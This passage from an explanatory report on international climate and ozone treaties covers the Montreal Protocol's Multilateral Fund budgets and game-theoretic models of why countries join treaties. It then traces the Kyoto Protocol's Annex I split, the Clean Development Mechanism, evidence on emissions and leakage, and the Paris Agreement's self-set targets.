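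The Fund has lasted far longer than its original three years. Its budget rose to $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and stayed between $450 million and $573 million for every three-year period up to 2023. For 2024 to 2026 the parties agreed on a record $965 million. By then the Fund was also paying for cuts in HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, which the Kigali Amendment of 2016 had brought under the protocol. The budgets for 1991 to 2026 add up to about $6.2 billion, but this total counts any money carried over from one period to the next twice.

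The estimated need for 2027 to 2029 was higher still, at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion. allAfrica's *Rwanda*, a news report from the negotiations in Kigali, attributes these figures to the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the expert body that advises the parties on each replenishment.

KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) credits the same range to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, but it probably came from the panel, whose job is to produce such estimates. KT Press also reports that the campaign group recommended a budget close to the previous $965 million.

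On 7 November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is 28 per cent below the previous budget and a little over half of the lower estimate. Only $360 million of it is new money, and the other $335 million is carried over from earlier contributions. The secretariat calls the package adequate, while EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates thought it fell short of what developing countries would need. But the large unspent balance suggests that slow spending, as well as reluctant donors, held the budget down.

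It is unclear whether the United States still pays into the Fund. The agreed total does not show that it does, because the total is a sum of pledges and donors have fallen behind before. At its 1991 share of 25 per cent, the United States would contribute $90 million of the new money, which the Fund would have trouble replacing.

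## How payments and trade bans change the decision to join

The dates on which countries joined the Montreal Protocol can't show how much the Multilateral Fund and the trade restrictions each influenced their decisions. In the 1990s economists studied the question with models in which governments join a treaty only if joining leaves their countries better off, and worked out how many would sign. The models are crude, but they explain why payments and trade bans work well together, and why some payments make countries less willing to join.

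### One country's choice

Suppose that joining a treaty costs a country 10 units because it has to give up a cheap chemical, and that giving it up improves the country's own environment by 2 units. The country also benefits from other countries' restraint, but it gets that benefit whether or not it joins, so the benefit doesn't affect its decision. Staying out is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8 units more than joining. Economists call a country that stays out and benefits from the others' efforts a free rider.

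If we assume that a tie goes to joining, the country joins for a payment of 8. It also joins without any payment if the members' trade restrictions would cost it 8 as an outsider, or for a payment of 5 combined with a trade loss of 3. The rule is:

payment for joining + trade loss from staying out ≥ 8

Paying a country 8 to join costs the donors the full 8, while a successful threat to ban trade costs them almost nothing because they never have to carry it out.

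An exemption removes the cost of joining, so an exempt country needs no inducement, but it also does nothing for the environment. If there are a hundred countries and each one's restraint brings a benefit of 2 to every country, exempting one country gives up a total benefit of 200 to save a cost of 10. *Side Payments or Exemptions* therefore suggests that payments could be a more efficient and direct way than exemptions to treat developing countries fairly in a climate treaty.

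### The tipping point

An outsider's trade loss depends on how many of its customers and suppliers are members. Suppose each member adds 0.1 to it:

| Members so far | Trade loss from staying out | Payment still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 50 | 5 | 3 |
| 80 | 8 | 0 |

Without payments, countries outside the treaty join only if it already has at least 80 members, and then all of them join. A payment of 5 lowers that threshold to 30. Donors might be able to stop paying once there are 81 members, because any country that left would lose 8 in trade with the other 80, so none needs a payment to stay.

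Every government might be content in a treaty with a hundred members and still refuse to be the first to join. Many environmental treaties therefore have a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only after a set number of countries have joined. A government can then ratify early without bearing the costs alone. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice) models countries that choose the minimum themselves. In the model, the countries accept a binding minimum, but some of them still stay out of the resulting coalition.

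### Why large treaties struggle to hold their members

Since treaties depend on consent, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Without trade bans or payments, members can punish a country that leaves only by relaxing their own efforts. Barrett (1994) modeled this situation in two ways in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* and found in both that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

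*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a simpler version in which countries are identical and each chooses whether to cooperate. The figures from the example fit this set-up, since restraint costs a country 10 and brings 2 to every country, itself included. If six countries cooperate, each gets 6 × 2 − 10 = 2. If one leaves and the other five carry on, each of the five gets 5 × 2 − 10 = 0, which is no better than giving up. Their threat to give up is therefore believable, and it keeps the sixth country in.

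If one of a hundred members left, the other 99 would each get 99 × 2 − 10 = 188 by keeping to the treaty. Nobody would expect them to give that up just to punish one country, so the threat fails and every member is tempted to leave.

The same logic can support a treaty of 200 countries, but only if they gain very little by cooperating. If restraint costs each country 10, one country's restraint could bring each of the others no more than about 0.05. Together the 200 countries would spend 2,000 for a net gain of only about 10. Barrett concludes that the international system can sustain full cooperation among all states only when the total gains are small, that is, when "a global agreement isn't really needed".

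Barrett also argues that getting countries to join is harder than getting them to comply. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so a punishment strong enough to stop countries from leaving will also stop them from cheating. He points out that the Montreal Protocol has such a punishment, in its trade sanctions against non-parties, and that the Kyoto Protocol does not. He concedes that real countries are far from identical, and the exact numbers should not be taken literally.

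### Paying newcomers out of the members' gains

If six countries cooperate in the example, a seventh will join for a payment of 8. This costs each of the six about 1.33, less than the 2 each gains from the newcomer's restraint. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, called such payments self-financed transfers. They found that stable coalitions usually include only a fraction of the negotiating countries, but that these transfers can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country.

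But the original members now have a reason to leave. With seven countries in, an original member gets 7 × 2 − 10 − 1.33 = 2.67. If it leaves, it gets 12 and pays nothing, because the other six will stay in, which is still worth 2 to each of them before the newcomer's payment. The enlargement therefore lasts only if the original members are somehow committed to staying, as Carraro and Siniscalco noted.

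Finus (2004) objected in *Modesty pays* that this more or less assumes the answer. Cooperation will of course go better if some countries cooperate whatever their incentives, and such commitment does not fit a theory in which every treaty must enforce itself. The objection seems logically right, but some governments do come close to being committed. The industrial countries that agreed in London to give up CFCs entirely were going to bear that cost anyway, and a payment to China or India protected what they were already spending.

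Countries that stay outside a treaty can also pay into it so that others will join. Ansink and Withagen (2016) modelled this in *Members, Joiners, Free-Riders, Supporters*. In their model, each supporter pays just enough to be no worse off than a free rider, which makes the commitment easier to believe. Under fairly mild conditions, the coalition grows and everyone gains. But they knew of no environmental treaty that non-participants had supported this way.

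### The hold-out problem

A payment can backfire if a country has to stay outside the treaty to get it. Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, studied a scheme under discussion for the climate, in which members pay non-members to cut their emissions. If membership were fixed, members would get cuts worth more to them than the payments, and non-members would lose nothing. But countries choose whether to join, and a country that expects payment as an outsider has less reason to do so.

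In Hoel and Schneider's model, members choose the emissions that are best for the group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. Staying out also does a country more harm as membership grows, perhaps because its government dislikes breaking a norm that most others keep, or because the country loses trade. Hoel and Schneider then counted how many countries would join with and without payments to outsiders.

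| Countries in the world | Members without payments | Members with payments to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 20 | 14 | 3 |
| 100 | 54 | 3 |

Payments can also leave the environment worse off. In one of their cases, a hundred countries should ideally cut emissions by 60 per cent, from 100 units to 40. Without payments, 54 countries join and bring the total down to about 82. With payments, only three remain members. They pay the 97 outsiders for small cuts, and emissions stay near 98.

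Hoel and Schneider warn against drawing policy from a single example, and their assumptions may be too favorable to payments. They hold the social cost of staying out constant, though they suspect that a formal system of paying outsiders would make staying out more respectable. One exception to their result is that a treaty of all countries that is stable without payments remains stable with them, because there are no outsiders to pay.

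The Multilateral Fund avoids the worst of this by paying only countries that have joined, but countries still have an incentive to bargain before joining. A country that would accept 3 has good reason to insist on 8, because donors don't know the least it would accept. China announced its condition for joining, waited, and got a fund. The Fund limits such bargaining by covering only agreed incremental costs, which depend on what a factory has to spend and not on how reluctant its government claims to be.

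### When the money, the ban or the benefit falls short

The country that joins because of a payment of 5 and a trade loss of 3 is relying on promises. If governments expect donors to deliver only 60 per cent of what they pledge, an offer of 5 is worth 3, and the tipping point rises from 30 members to 50. This worry is realistic, since Finus reports large backlogs of unpaid contributions under environmental protocols that provide for transfers. If the money stops after a country has joined, the country may leave, or it may stay and quietly miss its targets.

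Donors run the opposite risk, which Ansink and Withagen describe as countries that join, take the money and run. Paying in instalments against results, as the Fund later did in China, reduces that risk but leaves the recipient waiting for money it has already earned.

How well a trade ban works depends on whether members are willing to apply it, and a ban on a large economy also hurts exporters and consumers in the countries that impose it. If outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the members will back down, each member adds 0.05 to the expected trade loss instead of 0.1. The tipping point without payments then doubles from 80 to 160 members, out of roughly 200 states. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, add that some members may gain from the treaty but lose from carrying out its sanctions, so members may disagree about whether to use them.

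Eichner and Pethig (2015) tested an embargo in a numerical model of a world that trades fuel, with two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and in how much climate change harms them. Depending on the model's inputs, the embargo was unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases it would have held a global treaty together, but the members would not have wanted to impose it. Payments among the members sometimes solved that problem, presumably by compensating those that lost most from the embargo. So payments may be needed to make a trade threat believable as well as to attract new members.

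Barrett later doubted that trade restrictions could make a Kyoto-style climate treaty work, because restrictions strong enough to do so might not be credible or legitimate. He recommended separate but linked agreements for individual gases and sectors, each enforced in the way that suited it.

The reward for joining must also be something that outsiders cannot get. Cleaner air reaches everyone, so it gives a country no reason to sign. Carraro and Siniscalco suggest linking an environmental treaty to cooperation on technology, whose benefits members can largely keep to themselves. But if the payment of 5 takes the form of technology, and outsiders can get 4 of the 5 by copying it, joining adds only 1 and the tipping point rises to 70 members.

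Sharing research only among members also gives them a reason to keep other countries out, because their competitive edge shrinks as more countries get the research. In one of Carraro and Siniscalco's cases, the existing members do best by shutting out countries that want to join. Exclusive research sharing is therefore a poor way to achieve universal participation unless the members agree in advance to admit everyone.

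### Hoffmann's view: participation as a norm

These models treat a government's aims as fixed and examine what would change its decision. In *Ozone Depletion and Climate Change*, the international relations scholar Matthew Hoffmann (2005) attributes the aim of including every state to participation norms, which are shared ideas about who ought to take part in the response to a global problem. He argues that these norms shaped how states perceived the problems and defined their own interests. He traces how universal participation emerged in the ozone talks and later developed in the climate negotiations, using case studies that begin in 1986 and computer simulations of how norms arise and change.

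When the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in London in 1990, about a hundred countries were still outside it. On economic grounds, the only ones that needed to join were those likely to use enough CFCs to matter, a short list headed by China and India. The wish to have all hundred join needs another explanation, and a norm of universal participation is a plausible one. Such a norm could also help explain why some small countries joined before the Multilateral Fund existed, although the economic models can explain that too.

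The norm seems to explain costly decisions less well. Near-universal membership was already an established goal when the parties added methyl bromide to the protocol, yet China delayed ratifying that change for years. Hoel and Schneider's social cost of staying out covers part of Hoffmann's point, because it counts disapproval as one more disadvantage of not joining, but it leaves out his larger claim that governments learned to see their interests differently. That claim is hard to test against the models, because a government that has come to want universal participation would sign the same treaty as one that has merely calculated that it would lose by staying out.

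### When a few large actors are enough

If negotiators seek universal participation partly out of habit, they may sometimes do better without it. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, an economists' commentary on climate talks, recommends negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters. It argues that emissions would still fall even if those talks split into two or three competing treaties. In *Beyond Kyoto*, Carraro also thinks it quite unlikely that all countries would sign one agreement, even with transfers and links to other issues, and expects several regional agreements at best.

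Whether a small group of countries is enough depends mainly on what the countries outside it do. Suppose twenty countries produce 90 of the world's 100 units of a pollutant and cut their output by half, which saves 45 units. If a third of the lost production moves abroad, the saving falls to 30. If the outsiders' economies also grow and their own output rises from 10 units to 55, the saving disappears. The ozone negotiators faced this second problem as refrigerators spread in Asia. A small group could be enough for much longer if the activity is expensive to move and slow to start up elsewhere.

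A large membership also does not guarantee that a treaty changes what countries do. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions of 1992. In a chapter for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, Barrett asked whether the two treaties achieved full cooperation or only recorded what each country would have done anyway.

But the largest countries are also the hardest to bring in with payments and trade bans. A trade ban is a weaker threat to a country with a large home market, and paying it to change its industries costs far more than paying Sri Lanka or Tunisia. A large country also knows that the treaty depends on it, so it is in the best position to hold out.

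## Two lists of countries under the climate convention and Kyoto, 1992 to 2012

The UN climate convention of 1992 gave heavier duties to the industrial and former communist states in Annex I, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 turned those duties into binding emission targets. Countries outside Annex I had no targets, and their exemption had no end date, unlike the ten-year delay that the Montreal Protocol had given developing countries.

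### Article 3.1 and its two readings

Under the principle of CBDR in Article 3.1 of the convention, parties should protect the climate in line with "their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore take the lead (United Nations, 1992).

Governments can read the phrase as a duty based on past emissions or on ability to pay. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, and the preamble notes that developed countries produced the largest share of historical and current emissions.

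In 1992, obligations based on income would have fallen on mostly the same countries as obligations based on past emissions, so negotiators could leave the choice open. But the two bases diverge as economies change. An oil exporter that grew rich in the 1970s has heavy obligations on the basis of income and fairly light ones on the basis of past emissions. The opposite is true of a former communist state with a century of heavy industry and a collapsing economy. Article 3.1 doesn't rank the two bases, so each government can cite the one that suits it.

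The Annex I list did not closely follow either income or emissions per person. *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations* (Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa, 2012) compared countries on and off the list, using data mostly from 2007. On average, Annex I countries were about four times as rich per person and emitted two and a half times as much carbon dioxide per person. But Qatar, which was not on the list, had an income of $78,851 per person, while Ukraine, which was on it, had $6,830. The highest emissions per person outside Annex I, about 77 tonnes, were four times the highest within it.

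### Article 4.7 and the promise of money

At first, the convention required all parties only to publish inventories of their emissions and report on their climate measures. Annex I countries also agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. According to the United Nations University, the European Community and Japan had backed that target, the United States had opposed it, and the final text made it voluntary.

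Article 4.3 of the convention also required a richer subset of Annex I countries, listed in Annex II, to pay the "agreed full costs" of developing countries' reporting and the "agreed full incremental costs" of their other measures. This formula was much the same as the Multilateral Fund's. The money went through the Global Environment Facility, which the World Bank and two UN agencies ran jointly.

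Under Article 4.7, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether developed countries deliver the finance and technology they promised. The article also states that economic development and the end of poverty are developing countries' "first and overriding priorities".

The London Amendment to the Montreal Protocol had used similar wording two years earlier, but it applied that wording to a phase-out with set dates and included a procedure for countries that had received no help. Article 4.7 has no such procedure, and the duties it qualifies have no numerical targets. In practice, countries used it mainly to argue with each other. A developing country could answer any demand for cuts by saying the money had not arrived, donors could reply that the convention set no amount, and neither could easily show that the other was in breach.

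### How the list closed, 1995 to 2005

At their first conference, in Berlin in spring 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate stronger commitments. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, this Berlin Mandate called for numerical limits for Annex I countries for dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. Other countries would get no new commitments in these talks. India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1* shows developing countries using both readings of CBDR in Berlin. They said that the Annex I countries had caused the problem, and that they had less money themselves and had to deal with poverty first.

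The exemption was therefore a condition of the talks. Negotiators could not discuss what Mexico or South Korea might reasonably do, even if it was much less than they asked of Germany.

The Kyoto Protocol followed in December 1997. According to UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol*, the protocol set emissions targets for 37 industrial and former communist states and the European Union, averaging 5 per cent below 1990 levels over the five years from 2008 to 2012. For example, a country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a 5 per cent target could emit an average of 95 million tonnes a year, or 475 million tonnes over the whole period.

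Annex I had no graduation rule, so a country that grew rich or began to emit heavily stayed off the list. Volunteering for a target was also hard. In 1998 Argentina and Kazakhstan offered to take one on, but other developing countries blocked them because they feared a precedent. *The institutionalization of a cleavage* (Castro and Kammerer, 2021) explains that the rules let a country have its own target only if it joined Annex I, which might have cost Argentina some of its development aid. The list did gain a few European states in the 1990s, such as Croatia and Slovenia. But when the parties began to consider targets for the years after 2012, their decision again covered only Annex I countries (UNFCCC, 2005).

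### The Clean Development Mechanism

Kyoto offered countries without targets a benefit through its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). A project that cut emissions in one of these countries earned credits, which a country with a target could buy and count as its own reductions.

Suppose a company in Brazil captures methane leaking from a landfill, and this helps the climate as much as cutting 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The project earns 100,000 credits a year. A Dutch power company buys them, and the Netherlands can then emit 100,000 tonnes more than its target would otherwise allow. World emissions are the same as if the Netherlands had made the cut, but the cut costs less, and Brazil gets investment and equipment.

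If the landfill would have captured the methane anyway, the credits represent no cut, and selling them raises world emissions by 100,000 tonnes. The CDM could also give companies a reason to pollute. Making HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, creates a powerful greenhouse gas as waste, and destroying that waste earned credits, so a company could profit from building a plant partly to destroy its waste. By 2005 the problem was serious enough that the parties adopted a separate decision on new HCFC-22 plants.

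The CDM also helped the poorest countries in small ways. The least developed countries paid no registration fee for projects, and small island states had a reserved seat on its board. A levy on its credits was the main source of money for the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change.

Unlike the Multilateral Fund, which paid developing countries to meet their own limits, the CDM paid them for cuts that a richer country then used to meet its limit. Only countries without targets could host CDM projects, so any that joined Annex I would have lost this income and taken on the cost of meeting a target. This resembles the scheme Hoel and Schneider warned about, in which payments to outsiders give them a reason to stay outside. The unlisted countries were parties to Kyoto, but they were outsiders in the sense that they had no targets.

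### The Byrd–Hagel vote and the shrinking coverage

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate passed a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The vote was 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, according to the Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). The resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), opposes any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. It also opposes new limits for Annex I countries unless developing countries accept "new specific scheduled commitments" in "the same compliance period".

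The senators did not ask for equal targets, so a promise by China to slow the growth of its emissions would presumably have been enough if it had come with dates. Read literally, their condition excluded a ten-year delay like Montreal's, because the developing countries' limits would have begun in a later period. The Berlin Mandate ruled out any new commitment for these countries, so no agreement could satisfy both it and the Senate.

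The resolution was not binding, but the United States cannot ratify a treaty of this kind without two-thirds of the Senate, and it never ratified Kyoto. Cossins, in *The Legacy of Kyoto*, attributes the American exit to the refusal of China and other developing countries to accept cuts. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the resolution also cites job losses and energy prices, and some of the 95 senators might have opposed any costly target, whatever China did. The objection also outlasted Kyoto. Biniaz points out in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel* that the resolution was not limited to the agreement then under negotiation.

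Canada did ratify Kyoto, but in December 2011 it announced that it would withdraw, and it left a year later. Its emissions were well above its target, and leaving spared it the cost of buying credits to cover the difference. Its government also argued that a treaty without limits on the United States or China could not work.

In Doha in late 2012, the parties agreed on a second round of emissions targets for 2013 to 2020, averaging 18 per cent below 1990 levels. Japan and Russia took no targets in this round. The countries with targets had produced roughly a fifth to a quarter of world emissions in the first period, and in the second about 12 to 15 per cent, depending on the year and the gases counted. The new targets needed acceptance by 144 of the 192 parties, most of which had no target, and took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

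Emissions from countries outside the list were growing fast. The National's *A quarter of a century on, what did the Kyoto Protocol achieve* (2022) puts China's carbon dioxide emissions at 3.57 billion tonnes in 1997 and 5.88 billion in 2005, and they passed those of the United States in 2006. World emissions rose by 44 per cent between 1997 and 2012, mainly because of growth in developing countries, according to Harvard University's lecture notes *Kyoto protocol and Paris agreement*.

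### Whether Kyoto cut emissions at home

The countries that took part comfortably met their combined target. Emissions in those with second-period targets averaged 22 per cent below 1990 levels, according to UN Climate Change's *Emission Reductions under the Kyoto Protocol Pave the Way for Increased Ambition* (2024), although they rose in seven of these countries. But this is weak evidence of Kyoto's effect, because emissions in the communist countries fell when their economies collapsed just after 1990, and the countries that stayed for a second round were probably the ones that found cuts easiest.

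A fair test compares a country's emissions with what they would have been without the treaty, which nobody can observe. Governments chose whether to ratify, and those that cared about the climate might have cut emissions anyway. To address this, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *What a Difference Kyoto Made*, used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict ratification. Governments that guarded their sovereignty were wary of both the court and Kyoto, so membership helps predict who ratified, and it should have no effect of its own on emissions. That assumption is debatable, since a government that likes international rules may also adopt other environmental ones. Aichele and Felbermayr later used the same approach to estimate that Kyoto had cut domestic emissions by 7 or 8 per cent.

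Another method, synthetic control, compares each country with a weighted mix of countries without targets whose emissions had followed a similar path. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a version of it to estimate what the industrial countries would have emitted without Kyoto. Their actual emissions were about 7 per cent lower, according to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*. Almer and Winkler's *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* also used synthetic control, but found very little evidence of a reduction among the major emitters with targets. The two results may be compatible, because Maamoun's figure is an average across countries. The reduction could have come largely from smaller countries, or been too small to detect in individual countries.

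Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026) give a larger estimate in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, using data on 197 countries from 1990 to 2020. They compared countries that had ratified with those that had not yet ratified, and found emissions about 9 per cent lower after ratification. They found no clear effect from the second round. Their method counts every country that ratified, including China, which had no target, so the 9 per cent can't be read as the effect of the targets.

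The evidence is more direct for the EU's carbon market. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that it cut CO2 emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8 per cent, between 2008 and 2016. That is almost half the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto. Europe might have set up such a market without the treaty, but a binding target made it more urgent.

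Kyoto probably cut emissions in the listed countries by a few per cent, which was small compared with the growth elsewhere. China's emissions in 2005 alone were 2.3 billion tonnes above their 1997 level, nearly twice what the European carbon market saved in nine years.

### Leakage to countries without targets

Some of the reduction may also have come from emissions moving abroad. Kyoto had no trade restrictions like the Montreal Protocol's to prevent this, but restrictions against non-parties would not have helped because China was a party.

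In *Kyoto and carbon content trade*, Aichele and Felbermayr combined trade records with data on what each industry buys from others and how much it emits, to calculate the emissions that one country's purchases caused in another. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* applies this method to a larger dataset. It finds that a binding target raised the carbon in a country's imports from countries without targets by around 8 per cent, and made its imports about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive.

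A country can cut its own emissions by 7 per cent, increase its imported carbon by 8 per cent and still reduce the total. If it starts with 100 units emitted at home and 20 emitted abroad to make its imports, its own emissions fall to 93 and its imported carbon rises to 21.6, so 1.6 of the 7 units saved have leaked. But Felbermayr (2018) reports that Kyoto lowered emissions within countries' borders without affecting their carbon footprints, which add the carbon in imports and subtract the carbon in exports. That would mean leakage cancelled the whole gain, unless the data were too noisy to show a small one.

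The data behind this work cover 40 countries from 1995 to 2007 (Aichele 2013) and end just before the first Kyoto period began. They show what countries did as they ratified and prepared, and leakage could have been larger or smaller once the targets applied. China's exports were also growing rapidly in those years for reasons unrelated to climate policy, mainly its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. The studies try to separate Kyoto's effect from this growth, which is hard with so few years of data.

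### Whether the lists hardened the blocs

By 2009 the division was familiar enough to joke about. Castro and colleagues cite an Indian activist's article on why not to date an "Annex I guy", because he won't commit, takes up too much space and refuses to pay for dinner.

Their own study tested whether the list itself had divided countries, beyond the differences in wealth and emissions that had put them in separate groups. They used reports of about 90 days of open negotiations, from December 2007 to the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, to count how often each of 173 countries and coalitions supported statements by nine prominent ones. They then estimated how much Annex I membership changed that support, after allowing for factors such as income, emissions and voting at the UN.

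| Country or group making the statement | Change in support from Annex I countries, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Russia | +3.97 |
| European Union | +0.65 |
| United States | +0.36 (not statistically significant) |
| Saudi Arabia | −0.18 (not statistically significant) |
| Tuvalu | −0.21 |
| Alliance of Small Island States | −0.22 |
| African Group | −0.32 |
| India | −0.50 |
| China | −0.54 |

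Most of these numbers are small because open support was rare. The average country backed fewer than 1 per cent of anyone's statements, so a change of half a percentage point is substantial. The Russian figure is less reliable than it looks because the study counts the EU as a single speaker, which leaves few Annex I countries in the sample. A handful of Russia's neighbours could therefore account for much of the effect.

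Castro and Kammerer later extended the analysis to cover the years 1995 to 2013 and looked at both agreement and disagreement between pairs of countries. Countries were considerably more likely to side with members of their own group. The effect was stronger among the countries without targets, although these had much less in common with one another than the Annex I countries did. Castro and Kammerer conclude that the main cause was material, because these countries shared an exemption and wanted to keep it. They found little sign that a common identity had developed over time.

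An older alliance may explain part of this. Developing countries had negotiated together at the UN as the G77 since the 1960s, long before Annex I existed, and statistical controls may not fully account for the effect of that habit. But the blocking of Argentina and Kazakhstan fits the material explanation well, since both wanted to give up a privilege that the others feared losing next.

### The case for the two lists

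The lists achieved nearly universal membership. Kyoto has 192 parties, and the United States is the only very large emitter that never joined. Membership required almost nothing of most parties, so the number is weak evidence of cooperation. But membership kept almost every government in the same negotiations, with common methods for measuring emissions. More than 500 experts from 100 countries have helped review national inventories over two decades. The system now supports the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target.

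The fairness argument was also strong in the 1990s. Most developing countries had contributed little to the warming, and many of their people had no electricity. An emissions cap in 1997 would have restricted India's energy use at a stage of development when rich countries had faced no such limit, and India would almost certainly have refused it.

That justifies exempting developing countries at the start, but not a list with no rule for leaving it. Castro and Kammerer note that negotiators knew from the outset that a treaty without the large developing countries could not be enough, and expected these countries to take on more later. The Montreal Protocol had set a date for this, but Kyoto left it to future talks, in which every exempt country had a reason to refuse. It is far from clear that China and India would have accepted a date for carbon dioxide in 1997. They accepted one for CFCs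 only after donors had agreed to pay for the conversion, and replacing coal would have cost vastly more.

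## Countries set their own targets under the Paris Agreement, 2009 to 2026

The first Kyoto targets were due to end in 2012, and governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 but failed to agree on what would follow. On the last day, a few leaders settled on a short political text under which each country would decide for itself what to do. Six years later, the Paris Agreement put that method, called self-differentiation, into a treaty.

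### Two empty tables in Copenhagen

The UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) ends with two blank tables. By 31 January 2010, Annex I countries were to enter emissions targets for 2020 in the first, and other countries were to enter "mitigation actions" in the second. Countries did not negotiate the figures. The old division between Annex I and other countries remained, but it now determined which table a country filled in rather than whether it had to act. Only the least developed countries and small island states could treat action as voluntary.

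Developing countries agreed to report every two years and to accept "international consultations and analysis" of those reports. Actions paid for with foreign money would face stricter checks. Industrial countries promised them close to $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and set a goal of mobilizing $100 billion a year by 2020. The $100 billion could include private money, and it depended on "meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". Industrial countries also no longer had to bargain over the size of their own targets, as they had in Kyoto.

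The Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, thought these countries had conceded too much (TWN 2010). It objected that they had accepted a "low emission development strategy" as indispensable when nobody had defined the term, so donors could use it as a test for aid. It also expected rich countries to demand next that developing countries name the year their emissions would peak.

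The Copenhagen Accord had no legal force. A handful of leaders brokered it, according to C2ES's *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, and some of the governments left out refused to adopt it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) records that these governments called the process "undemocratic". The conference therefore only "took note" of the accord and let countries sign up to it afterwards.

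### The announcement by the United States and China, 2014

The talks that led to Paris began in 2011 with a mandate for an agreement that would apply to all parties. At the Warsaw conference in 2013, the parties asked every country, on or off the Annex I list, to prepare the same kind of climate plan, an NDC. One of the two officials who chaired the talks claimed that NDCs would not have happened if the chairs had not boldly put forward that decision (IIED, 2021). He may be overstating his own part, since countries had already tried self-chosen pledges at Copenhagen, but the Warsaw decision did end the use of separate tables for countries on and off the list.

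In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' targets together. The United States would cut its emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and by then about 20 per cent of its energy would come from sources other than fossil fuels.

China thereby dropped its position that only Annex I countries had to commit to a date, and the United States stopped asking for the same kind of target from both countries. China's promise was specific and scheduled, as the US Senate had demanded of developing countries in 1997, but it came due five years after the American one and didn't say how high China's emissions would peak. The two governments also agreed to add the words "in light of different national circumstances" to CBDR. Because the two largest emitters had both made commitments on paper, neither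 could use the other's lack of one as an excuse.

### What each side gave up in Paris

In December 2015 developing countries accepted the Paris Agreement, which has no annex listing countries with targets and requires every party to submit a plan. In doing so, they also gave up Kyoto's binding targets for rich countries. The European Union had wanted binding targets too, ideally for all large emitters, but settled for binding procedures.

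American law was one reason for this. The Senate had ratified the climate convention unanimously in 1992, and Presidents Obama and Biden relied on that vote to join the Paris Agreement without a new Senate vote, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). A binding emissions target would probably have required Senate approval, which Obama had no chance of getting. On the last day in Paris, American officials objected that the final draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. The secretariat changed the word to "should" as a correction of a drafting error.

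### What binds and what does not

Article 2.2 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* applies the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to the whole treaty "in the light of different national circumstances", and Article 4.3 uses the same phrase for each country's plan. The added words allow a country's duties to change as its circumstances do, which Annex I did not. But the treaty doesn't list which circumstances count or appoint anyone to judge them, so in practice each government assesses its own.

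Under Article 4.4, developed countries should keep taking the lead with economy-wide absolute targets, which limit a country's total emissions. The treaty encourages developing countries "to move over time towards" such targets, a soft form of graduation with no deadline. The treaty never defines a developed or a developing country, so a country that has grown rich joins the developed group only when its government decides to.

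Article 9 obliges developed countries to provide finance, but does not set a total or each country's share. It invites other countries to contribute voluntarily. Article 13 puts all countries under one reporting system, with emissions inventories, progress updates and expert review. Developing countries with limited capacity may report less often or in less detail.

| Duty | Article | Is it binding? |
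|---|---|---|
| Submit a plan every five years | 4.2, 4.9 | Yes |
| Pursue domestic measures aimed at the plan's target | 4.2 | Yes, but a breach is hard to prove |
| Make each plan stronger than the last | 4.3 | Arguable, since the text has "will" and not "shall" |
| Meet the target | 4.2 | No |
| Take the lead with economy-wide targets (developed countries) | 4.4 | No |
| Provide finance (developed countries) | 9 | Yes, but with no amount |
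| Report on emissions and progress | 13 | Yes, with flexibility for developing countries |

A country that promises a 40 per cent cut in emissions and achieves 10 has not broken the Paris Agreement if it submitted its plan, reported honestly and made a real attempt. Failing to submit a plan is a breach, even if the country's emissions fall by half. Article 15 limits the compliance committee to non-punitive measures, so neither country would face a penalty.

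### The court's opinion of July 2025

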